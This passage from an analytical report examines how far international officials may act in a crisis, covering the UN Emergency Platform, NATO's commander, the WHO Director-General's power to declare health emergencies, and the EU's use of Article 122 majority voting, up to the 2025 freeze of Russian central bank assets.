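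In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a much milder power, and the member states refused it. He proposed an Emergency Platform, which he set out in detail in March 2023, to coordinate the response to a "complex global shock" such as a pandemic, a breakdown in global trade or a major attack in cyberspace. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform when a shock was severe enough, after consulting governments and others. The platform would bring together states, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period and ask them for commitments. It would have no troops or money of its own and could not order a state to do anything.

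Some governments were nevertheless sceptical of the proposal. They worried about their sovereignty and about overlap with the Security Council and existing agencies, and they were reluctant to let one official judge whether the trigger had occurred. Early drafts of the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, still provided for emergency platforms, but the final text does not. In it, member states define a complex global shock, specify that an armed conflict alone does not count as one, and recognise the Secretary-General's role in bringing governments together. They also ask the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them.

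The states therefore accepted a description of the trigger but attached no new power to it. NATO's members had given their commander more authority because they largely agreed on the threat and could withhold their own troops. The UN's 193 members had no such agreement, and some expected a platform might one day deal with a crisis on their own territory.

### Who controls the official

The main objection to advance delegation is that elected governments lose control of decisions for which voters will hold them responsible. *NATO's revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments* (Williams and Lunn, 2024) makes a version of this argument about planning before a crisis. Williams and Lunn, who had both worked for NATO, wrote that the regional plans ran to a reported 4,500 pages, gave no costs and had received very little parliamentary scrutiny. SACEUR's headquarters now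 negotiates directly with national military staffs over the forces it needs, whereas during the Cold War such requests went through a planning system that governments controlled. Williams and Lunn feared that ministers would find it almost impossible to refuse a general who said that an approved plan required more troops.

They also pointed out that NATO's military authorities had begun work without political guidance on a strategy for contesting Russia, while the Council still treated Russia as a partner. The objection is serious because it suggests that officials can shape the choices politicians later make, though it does not show that SACEUR can start a war alone.

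Defenders can point to several safeguards. The Council sets the conditions under which SACEUR moves troops and must authorise any new operation. Governments decide which forces to lend and can attach caveats, formal limits on where or how their troops may serve. In many NATO command posts, national officers known as red-card holders can stop their country's forces from carrying out an order.

These safeguards are strong in practice. Thomas Randall, SACEUR's legal adviser for nine years, wrote in the NATO Legal Gazette that national instructions always prevail over NATO orders. During the war in Afghanistan, one ally kept its detainees for weeks, although the plan it had approved in the Council required it to hand them over to the Afghan authorities. When SACEUR sent a four-star general to ask why, the country's representative, a colonel, replied that he was not authorised to answer.

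National control of this kind protects governments, but it can let one of them block action after they have jointly decided to act, when a refusal may endanger other countries' soldiers. It does little to help parliaments, because the plans and most of the caveats are secret. A separate weakness is that withdrawing a delegated power in a consensus body normally requires consensus too, so a single government can keep the arrangement in force unless a sunset clause ends it.

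## Declaring a global health emergency

The Director-General of the WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) without a vote by the member states. This gives the Director-General more freedom than NATO's commander, who has often asked governments first. But the declaration is only a warning, and governments still make nearly every decision about the response.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly 200 countries, give the Director-General of the World Health Organization the power to declare a global health emergency. Directors-General used this power eight times between 2009 and 2024, and again in May 2026 for an Ebola epidemic in central Africa.

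### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

1. A government that learns of a suspicious outbreak has 48 hours to assess it. Officials ask whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS.
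2. The WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial information. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
3. The Director-General judges whether the event meets the definition of a PHEIC. It must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.
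4. The Director-General consults the affected government. If they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it and then ask an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must first advise on whether there is an emergency at all. The Director-General picks its members from a roster of specialists. The affected government can present its case to them but cannot block the outcome.
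5. The Director-General makes the final decision, and the committee's advice does not bind it.
6. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, isolation and travel. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they cannot outlast the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. The emergency itself has no such limit. The one for polio began in 2014, and the WHO was still extending it in 2025.

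The temporary recommendations are only advice. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists separate recommendations on the current Ebola epidemic for affected countries, their neighbours and all other countries. WHO asks affected countries to screen departing travellers and investigate possible cases within 24 hours, advises all others against suspending flights or refusing entry, and asks every government to report each quarter on what it has done. A government may still close its border, but the regulations require it to inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO cannot punish it for refusing to reopen.

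A declaration can still trigger other responses. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day Zero* (2026) treated the Ebola declaration as the start of the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days. Donors and drug companies may also treat a declaration as a signal to act.

### SARS and the origin of the power

Before 2005 the International Health Regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could make recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak. Many governments kept quiet to protect their trade or their reputation. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes this as a national veto in practice. Debate about reform began in the mid-1990s but made little progress, because nobody could agree on how to define an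 emergency caused by an unknown disease.

SARS, then an unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources. In March 2003 the WHO issued a global alert, and Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland called the disease a "worldwide health threat". From April it also warned travellers to stay away from the worst-affected places in China, Hong Kong and Canada, although member states had never authorised such warnings. The WHO also broke with custom by publicly criticising China for withholding information.

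The affected governments protested in public while working to meet the WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings. The outbreak ended with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and governments generally considered the response a success. In 2005 they adopted new regulations that covered any threat to international health, allowed the WHO to use unofficial reports, and gave the Director-General the power to declare an emergency. The regulations took effect in 2007. Some lawyers argued that the WHO's constitution had already allowed what Brundtland did, but Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen point out that the member states still thought they needed new rules.

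### Swine flu and the charge of overreaction

WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April 2009, about a month after doctors in Mexico saw the first cases of a new influenza. On 11 June she declared a pandemic, the top level of a separate WHO scale for influenza.

By then the WHO had quietly changed the description of a pandemic on its website, removing a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" and requiring only that the disease had spread around the world. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the change allowed Chan to declare a pandemic even though this flu was no more severe than other seasonal outbreaks.

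Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that depended on a pandemic declaration, and the WHO's alert activated eleven of them. Those governments had to spend heavily on large stocks of vaccine that they did not use. The alert was not legally binding, but it triggered obligations that the governments had accepted in advance.

Critics also objected to the secrecy around the Emergency Committee. The WHO had named only the chair, to shield the committee from outside pressure. It published the other names in August 2010, after the pandemic was over, and journalists found that many members had close ties to drug companies that had profited from the pandemic. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe held an inquiry that year and found grave shortcomings in how the WHO had made its decisions.

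In 2011, an independent review commissioned by the WHO criticised the secrecy and the confusing definitions but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. The charge of overreaction also relies partly on hindsight. In April 2009 the death rate among young adults in Mexico looked unusually high, and nobody knew how dangerous the virus would be. Researchers later estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, which is comparable to an ordinary flu season, but most of those who died were under 65.

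The WHO now publishes the names of committee members, their declared interests and a statement after each meeting. In 2013 it also replaced its influenza scale with a simpler one and told governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments. These changes made the process easier to check, but the Director-General still makes the final decision.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox

Five years after swine flu, critics made the opposite complaint, that the WHO had acted too slowly. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and by late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared an emergency only on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

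Emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June. They held back partly because they feared angering the affected governments and damaging their economies. Member states did not amend the regulations after this failure, but they set up a contingency fund in 2015 and a programme for health emergencies in 2016 so the WHO could send money and staff sooner.

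Similar hesitation followed when Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in August 2018. The committee advised against declaring an emergency three times, the last in June 2019, after the virus had crossed into Uganda. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, declared one that July, almost a year into the outbreak.

COVID-19 moved much faster. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its members were almost evenly split over whether to declare an emergency. Some thought it was too early, since there were few cases outside China and no clear sign that the virus was spreading in other countries. Tedros reconvened the committee a week later and declared an emergency on 30 January with its support. In that week the number of confirmed cases worldwide rose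 from under 600 to nearly 8,000.

An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared an emergency at the first meeting. But the panel found that many governments did little for weeks after the declaration. Some took the threat seriously only on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the regulations.

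In 2022 the committee split again, over mpox, a viral disease spreading in dozens of countries where it had previously been rare. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The opponents argued that the disease was rarely fatal, that it was mostly confined to men who have sex with men, and that a declaration could stigmatise them. The supporters thought that the outbreak met the definition of an emergency and that there was still time to stop it. Tedros sided with the minority and declared an emergency on 23 July, when more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths had been reported. It was the first time a Director-General had declared one without the committee's backing. The regulations clearly allowed this, and member states left the power in place when they next amended the regulations.

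### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

COVID-19 led to the broadest changes to the regulations since 2005. The United States proposed the first package in January 2022, and other governments then submitted more than 300 proposals. The World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

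The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The copy published by the Council of the European Union defines it as a PHEIC in which an infectious disease meets four conditions.

- It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
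- It requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action involving all of government and society.

The Director-General decides on a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as for a PHEIC. The new level does not let the WHO order lockdowns or close borders. The amendments also expanded the WHO's role in helping countries obtain vaccines and medicines, required each government to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee of states that promotes compliance but cannot enforce it.

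As in a silence procedure, an amendment to the regulations binds states that do not reject it by a deadline. But a rejection exempts only the state that makes it, so no single state can block an amendment for the others, and countries can end up with different rules.

Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had not yet given the required approval, and they intended to withdraw the rejection once that happened. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, had political objections. Five of the eleven are EU members, although the Council of the European Union had invited member states in May 2025 to accept the amendments without reservations wherever the EU had common rules.

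The procedural rejections resulted partly from an attempt to speed up the system. In 2022 governments shortened the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. Some parliaments could not finish their work in that time, so their governments rejected amendments they broadly supported.

The United States reversed its position on the amendments for political reasons. President Joe Biden's administration endorsed them in 2024 (*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024). Donald Trump's administration rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy" (9colonne, *USA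 and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*).

That objection exaggerates the WHO's power, since its recommendations remain advice and the regulations explicitly recognise each state's right to make its own health laws. But an alarm probably still puts pressure on governments. Most European governments later reported that the 2009 pandemic alert had been critical to their decision to buy vaccines.

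### The alarm in 2025 and 2026

The WHO declared no new emergency in 2025. In September it ended one over mpox in Africa that it had declared in August 2024.

On 15 May 2026 laboratory tests in the DRC confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, and the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. He told a WHO briefing on 20 May that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. He said he had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and considered the need for action urgent.

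WHO's written decision, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), addresses each of the three parts of the definition. The event was extraordinary because the DRC already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and 8 of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. The disease had spread internationally, since two travellers from the DRC had tested positive in Uganda's capital. Controlling it would require international cooperation. Tedros also decided that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. This was the first time he had to choose between the two levels for a new outbreak.

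Publishing these reasons was a clear improvement on the secrecy of 2009. Consultation also gave a say to the affected governments, but not to other states.

The early alarm did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that WHO renewed the emergency after the committee met on 18 August, and issued new recommendations on 24 August. By then Uganda had gone a month without a new case, but WHO reported that the committee considered the epidemic's rapid growth in the DRC a "grave concern". By the committee's third meeting, on 17 November, WHO had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Both countries had received the alarm at the same time, but Uganda started with two imported cases, while the DRC had a large, undetected outbreak in a war zone.

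By then the United States had left the WHO. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The withdrawal had little effect on the procedure, since a Director-General had never needed American consent to declare an emergency. It mainly affected funding and cooperation. The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, and in May 2025 the members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 about a fifth smaller than the WHO had first proposed.

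The United States also barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering, according to Anderson (2026) in Health Policy Watch, although the WHO had said that such restrictions "have no basis in science". The United States could have done this as a WHO member. In 2020, while still a member, it restricted entry from China within days of the COVID-19 declaration.

Rubio said the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the regulations, under which national governments are responsible for detecting outbreaks and the WHO only supports them. When reporters asked whether American funding cuts had delayed detection, Tedros declined to draw a direct link. He blamed the fighting, which had driven away health workers, and standard tests designed for a more common type of Ebola. The only laboratory in the country able to identify Bundibugyo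 virus was 1,700 kilometres from the outbreak.

### Whether a yes-or-no alarm comes too late

A Director-General whose only choice is whether or not to declare an emergency has a reason to wait. A declaration may lead to flight bans and lost trade for a country that reported its outbreak honestly, and one that turns out to be unnecessary makes the next less credible. The WHO emails from 2014 are good evidence that fear of these consequences caused delay.

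After that epidemic, an independent panel suggested adding an intermediate level of alert. In negotiations after COVID-19, governments considered a similar "early action alert" for events that did not amount to a PHEIC but still required advice from the WHO. They rejected it and instead adopted the pandemic emergency, which is a level above a PHEIC and so does not provide an earlier warning.

Supporters of the present system can reply that the WHO can publish outbreak reports, send experts and spend from its contingency fund without declaring an emergency. A lower alert might also prompt the same flight bans as a higher one, and the six-phase scale used for swine flu caused confusion too.

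An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*, experts said the 2024 mpox declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to affected countries quickly. In 2026 the Ebola declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation, but WHO staff thought the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months. An intermediate alert would not have shortened those months of spread, because nobody had identified the virus.

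The criticism is therefore strongest for the Ebola epidemics of 2014 and 2018 to 2019, when officials knew about the danger and hesitated for months. For COVID-19, the yes-or-no choice probably delayed the declaration by a week, and governments lost more time afterwards by responding slowly.

### How much discretion one official should have

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, by contrast, worry that the power is too easy to use. The Director-General chooses the committee, decides whether there is an emergency and then decides what to recommend. They argue that such powers can create an "emergency trap", in which an official who has the authority to declare emergencies faces fewer obstacles to treating the next problem as one and has more to gain by doing so. In their view, international organisations are especially vulnerable because they lack the parliaments, courts and critical public that restrain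 national governments.

The legal scholar Jasper Finke partly disagreed in Völkerrechtsblog's *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (2014). He thought the regulations mostly treat an emergency as a situation governed by rules, with set procedures and criteria for the recommendations. But he conceded that their soft wording leaves the Director-General considerable freedom over how far to follow those criteria. He wanted stronger rules rather than simply more power for the WHO.

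The record since 2014 offers little support for the emergency trap. Between 2013 and 2015 a committee met ten times about MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, without advising the WHO to declare an emergency, and another advised against declaring one over yellow fever in 2016. The WHO's worst timing errors have been delays. Kreuder-Sonnen later acknowledged in E-IR's *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* that a less assertive response to SARS could have had grave consequences, as the Ebola "fiasco" of 2014 suggested.

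Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen propose separating the two decisions. A body of member states, or some other committee, would declare the emergency, and only then could the Director-General decide what to recommend. This would give states a say they now lack. It would also take longer, and if the body worked by consensus, the country where an outbreak began might be able to block the declaration. This matters because such a country may issue denials, as China did in 2003.

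In 2022 the WHO's 34-country Executive Board set up a standing committee of governments that meets after an emergency declaration to review the situation and give advice, but cannot overturn the declaration. Governments also have no court to appeal to, although member states elect the Director-General and can refuse them a second term.

Governments can also limit the power themselves by choosing carefully which commitments a declaration triggers. The costliest effects of the 2009 alarm came from vaccine contracts they had signed in advance. If those contracts had also required evidence of severe illness, or a decision by the buyer's own health authorities, the WHO could have warned early without committing anyone to the purchase.

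## Switching to majority voting in the EU

A government can ignore most of a WHO alarm it disagrees with, but a regulation that EU ministers pass by qualified majority binds every member state, including those that voted against it. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows such votes on economic measures in a crisis. Ministers seldom used it before 2020, but have since used it to support wages, cap gas prices, lend money for weapons and keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen.

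### The article, clause by clause

Article 122 has two paragraphs (reprinted in full in Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). The first lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation". The second lets it grant EU money to a member state in severe difficulties caused by a natural disaster or an exceptional occurrence beyond its control. The rest of the text specifies who takes part and on what conditions.

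- "On a proposal from the Commission": Ministers cannot act until the Commission proposes something. Another treaty article requires them to be unanimous if they want to change the proposal against the Commission's will.
- "The Council … may decide": Where the treaties name no other voting rule, the Council votes by qualified majority, so no single government has a veto.
- "Shall inform the European Parliament": This duty applies only to financial assistance, and only after the decision. In ordinary EU lawmaking, Parliament has to agree to the text as well.
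- "In a spirit of solidarity between Member States": Governments should share the burden of the crisis, though the article leaves open how.
- "In particular if severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products": Shortages, notably of energy, are an example and not a requirement. Lawyers therefore disagree about which other economic troubles qualify.
- "Without prejudice to any other procedures": The Council should not use Article 122 to get around a procedure that the treaties already provide for the same purpose.

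The article does not contain the words "urgent" or "temporary", but lawyers infer both conditions from its exceptional character. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The European Parliament’s challenge to SAFE* treats urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity as the conditions for using the article.

Parliament has a small role in practice. Under a joint declaration by the three institutions, its members can discuss the budgetary consequences of an emergency proposal with the Council, but they cannot amend or reject the proposal.

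### How often ministers have used it

Published counts of Article 122 regulations differ widely. Kreilinger, a political scientist at the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, counts 13 since the current treaties took effect in December 2009. Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* gives 22, 17 of them after 2020.

| Period | Kreilinger | Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 to 2020 | 5 | 5 |
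| 2021 to 2025 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

Both counts give five regulations up to the end of 2020: one in the euro crisis of 2010, one in the migration crisis and three in the first year of the pandemic. They differ after that, probably because Kreilinger counts only new measures. He lists five energy regulations, all from 2022, but ministers later extended several of them with further regulations. Counting those extensions would close part of the gap. Just Security does not list the regulations behind its figure, so nobody can fully reconcile the two counts. On either count, ministers have used the article more than three times as often per year since 2020 as before.

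### Wages, recovery money and energy

In April 2020, with much of Europe in lockdown, the Commission proposed to lend governments up to €100 billion to support workers whose hours employers had cut. Ministers passed the regulation, known as SURE, on 19 May by majority voting, so no single government could veto it. But the Commission could not lend anything until every member state had signed a guarantee, which meant any one of them could still block the loans. The signing took until September. The first money went out in October, and nineteen countries eventually borrowed about €98 billion.

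The same thing happened on a larger scale with the EU's recovery fund. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion, and in December ministers used Article 122 to pass the regulation that set out what the money was for. Article 122 could not authorise the borrowing, which needed a separate unanimous decision and then ratification by all 27 member states. Hungary and Poland held up the package in November 2020 because they opposed a new condition tying EU money to respect for the rule of law. The last national ratifications came at the end of May 2021, and the Commission sold its first recovery bonds in June, almost eleven months after the leaders' agreement. Parliament also had a full vote on the law that governed the main spending programme.

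The energy measures of 2022 fit the article's wording best, since its example is energy shortages. On 20 July, as Russia was cutting gas deliveries, the Commission proposed that each country reduce its gas use by 15%. Ministers agreed six days later, after adding exemptions for countries with special difficulties. In the autumn they capped the revenues of some electricity producers and imposed a levy on the surplus profits of fossil-fuel companies. In December they agreed on joint gas purchases, faster permits for renewable energy and a cap on gas prices. Hungary voted against the price cap, while Austria and the Netherlands abstained. The cap expired in January 2025, and prices never rose high enough to trigger it.

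The levy was the most contentious measure because EU tax laws normally need unanimity. The oil company Exxon challenged it in court, and Poland sued over one of the energy regulations. Kreilinger reported in December 2025 that Poland had withdrawn its case but Exxon's was still going on. Private companies have a poor chance in such cases because, unlike member states and the European Parliament, they must first show that the regulation concerns them directly and individually. In *Moving towards a SAFE Defense Policy in Europe* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the lawyer Mattis Leson expected judges to dismiss all the companies' cases on this ground without examining how far Article 122 extends.

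### The defence loans and Parliament's lawsuit

Parliament took the Council to court in 2025 over Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. The Commission borrows on financial markets and lends to governments that want the money. In most cases at least two countries must buy together, and components from outside Europe may make up no more than 35% of a product's cost.

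The Commission proposed SAFE on 19 March 2025 and the Council adopted it on 27 May, 69 days later. The Council justified the emergency powers by citing the "current exceptional security context" and the need for urgent investment in weapons production.

Leson accepts that the security situation is exceptional but doubts that it was sudden. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for years, and American presidents had been pressing Europeans to spend more on defence since at least Barack Obama's time. Europe, he says, walked into the problem "with open eyes". He also argues that Parliament could have acted quickly, as it had for earlier defence laws.

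In 2023 Parliament and the Council needed only 78 days to pass a law to increase ammunition production, nine days longer than SAFE took. But they took about fifteen months to pass a law on joint arms purchases that the Commission had proposed in July 2022. The ammunition law was worth only €500 million, and a programme three hundred times larger would probably have led to more argument.

SAFE is also hard to call temporary. The EU stops paying out the loans at the end of 2030, but countries may take up to 45 years to repay them and begin repaying the principal only after ten. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, the EU must reserve part of its budget capacity to back the loans for 35 years from 2036. On solidarity, SAFE has no formula that directs money to the countries with the greatest need, and the three largest borrowers may together take up to 60%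 of the total. Leson compares this unfavourably with the pandemic recovery fund, which at least had published criteria.

Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a lawsuit by twenty votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Eunews. Parliament filed it on 20 August 2025 as case C-560/25. The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises Parliament's two complaints. The first is that SAFE is industrial policy, so the Council should have used Article 173, which gives Parliament a vote. The second is that the Council gave inadequate reasons for choosing Article 122.

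Parliament supports the loans and, according to Just Security, has asked for them to remain valid until a new law, passed with its participation, replaces the regulation. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Nineteen countries had applied for loans by the end of November 2025, and the Commission approved the first eight plans in January 2026. Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) reports that the first round closed that October with the approval of a €5.4 billion loan to Hungary. A victory for Parliament would therefore probably matter less for SAFE than for the next emergency, when the Commission would have to show more convincingly that it could not wait.

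### Freezing the Russian central bank's assets

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, using ordinary sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months. A single refusal would have released the money, and Hungary had threatened to withhold its consent. About €185 billion was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, and another €25 billion was in private banks, according to Liboreiro in *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets*.

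By late 2025 most governments were unwilling to run that risk again at the next renewal, due by the end of January. The Commission wanted to use the assets for a "reparations loan" to Ukraine, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia compensated it for the war. In November the press revealed a 28-point peace plan, drafted by American and Russian officials, that would have put part of the money into American-led investments in Ukraine and given the United States half the profits.

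The Commission proposed a freeze under Article 122 on 3 December. Ambassadors agreed to it on 11 December, and governments voted in writing the next day, nine days after the proposal. Hungary could not veto the use of a written vote, because the Council had already abolished that veto.

Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation. Just before the vote, Orbán called it unlawful and said that Brussels was about to "step over the Rubicon". Belgium also had serious doubts, because most of the money was held there and Euroclear might be held liable for it. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, questioned whether an economic emergency existed, but his government voted in favour.

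Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta then added a statement to the minutes. According to press reports that Kreilinger quotes, they warned that using Article 122 could have consequences "well beyond this specific case". They said its use should not "constitute precedent" for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy, and they asked the Commission to keep looking for less risky ways to finance Ukraine. Hungary and Poland had made a similar statement about the rule on written votes in 2020, but it did not keep that rule temporary.

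The regulation bans any transfer of the assets to the Russian central bank or to bodies that act for it. Courts in the EU may not enforce judgments that Russia obtains elsewhere over the ban, and financial institutions must report what they hold every three months. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the ban ends when all of these conditions hold:

- Russia has ended its war against Ukraine.
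- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for the EU economy.

The Commission must review the measure by 31 December 2026 and every twelve months after that. A review is weaker than a sunset clause because the freeze continues without a vote to renew it. Lifting it requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority in the Council. Under the sanctions, one government could release the money by refusing to renew them, whereas now a blocking minority can keep it frozen, as can the Commission by proposing nothing. The sanctions still exist alongside the new ban, but vetoing their renewal would no longer free the assets.

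### How far the opponents were from blocking it

A holdout is much weaker under majority voting. Hungary and Slovakia together had about 15 million people in 2024, or 3% of the EU's population. To block the freeze, they needed at least two more governments and a combined population share of more than 35%.

If Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta had voted with them, the six would have had enough member states to block the measure but only about 21% of the population, so the other 21 governments would still have won. Adding Spain would have raised their share to about 31%, still too little, while France instead of Spain would have brought it to about 36%, enough to block it. Thirteen governments could also have blocked the measure without any large country, because fewer than the required fifteen would then have been in favour. Under the sanctions procedure, Malta, with about 0.1% of the EU's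 population, could have stopped a renewal alone.

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested that ministers could also approve the reparations loan under Article 122. Belgium strongly opposed the loan, and diplomats told Liboreiro that outvoting the country that held most of the money would be politically unsustainable. Leaders dropped the idea a week after the freeze and chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. They had been willing to overrule two governments that wanted to keep a veto, but they would not overrule Belgium, which would have borne most of the loan's legal and financial risk.

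Kreilinger warned that governments that resented being outvoted on the freeze might veto other EU decisions that required unanimity.

### Whether the freeze is lawful

The Council of the EU's legal case for keeping Russia's money frozen depends on a chain of economic effects. According to the regulation's preamble, the war had already lowered growth in the typical member state by 1.9 percentage points a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with earlier forecasts, and governments had spent more than €365 billion to soften high energy prices. Russia was short of money by late 2025, so it would probably spend any funds it recovered on the war and on sabotage, drone incursions and cyberattacks in the EU. Those attacks would cause further economic damage, and a longer war would oblige the EU to spend more on Ukraine. The Council concluded that the freeze was an appropriate economic measure, and proportionate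 because the EU could reverse it.

*From Security to Economics* (Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the Council broke the treaties, mainly on the basis of Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. The article separates foreign policy from other fields so that ministers cannot avoid the unanimity that foreign policy requires. When a measure has several aims, EU judges look for the predominant one. Leichsenring and Popp note that the ban's wording is almost identical to that of the existing sanctions, and that the Commission proposed it as part of a plan to finance Ukraine. They see no reason why the same freeze should have been foreign policy in one law and economic policy in the next.

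They also object to how long the freeze could last. It could continue for decades if Russia never pays reparations, whereas the five energy regulations of 2022 all had end dates.

In a reply to their article, Bruno Striebel disagreed about Article 40. He pointed out that the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the article's current wording, which he considers ambiguous, and that judges have allowed the EU to pursue foreign-policy aims through other treaty articles. Leichsenring and Popp accepted the last point but answered that such aims must not predominate. Just Security takes a position between the two, finding that the freeze raises substantial questions under EU law because it was clearly designed to get around opposition, but that a broad reading of Article 122 could cover a crisis this serious.

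The economic damage and the risk that Russia would use the money for further attacks were both real. But almost any serious foreign threat harms the economy. If that were enough, ministers could move most sanctions to Article 122, and the unanimity rule would protect very little. The Council's public reasons are also incomplete. The measure's preamble mentions neither the threatened Hungarian veto nor the American peace plan, although both help to explain the timing. A senior diplomat told Liboreiro that the purpose was "essentially" to avoid renewing the freeze every six months. That aim is politically sensible, but it supports the critics' account of the measure's main purpose.

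Two challenges to the freeze have reached the EU's courts. The Russian central bank filed one on 27 February 2026, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). The bank complained that the regulation also denied it judicial protection. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists the case as T-150/26. Leichsenring and Popp had thought that a Russian challenge was very unlikely to succeed but that a member state might win.

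Hungary had brought such a case, C-186/26, by the end of March (Austrian Parliament, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26*, 2026). Orbán's party then lost the 12 April election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party by a landslide (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). It is unclear whether the new government has continued the case. Neither challenge appears to have led to a judgment on the freeze by early December 2026.

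Hungary has already lost a separate case about the same assets, in which it challenged a decision to spend the first instalment of extraordinary revenues from them on support for Ukraine's armed forces. The EU's General Court dismissed the action on 9 September 2026 because it had no power to review a decision so closely tied to political choices in foreign policy, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether the freeze is legal, but it suggests that the Council, by calling the freeze an economic measure under Article 122, unintentionally gave up much of the protection from judicial review that foreign-policy decisions have.

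If Hungary or another member state won, the older sanctions would keep the money frozen for the time being, but a single member state could again release it by vetoing their six-monthly renewal. The EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which the assets back, would also be less secure.

### A power agreed two decades ahead

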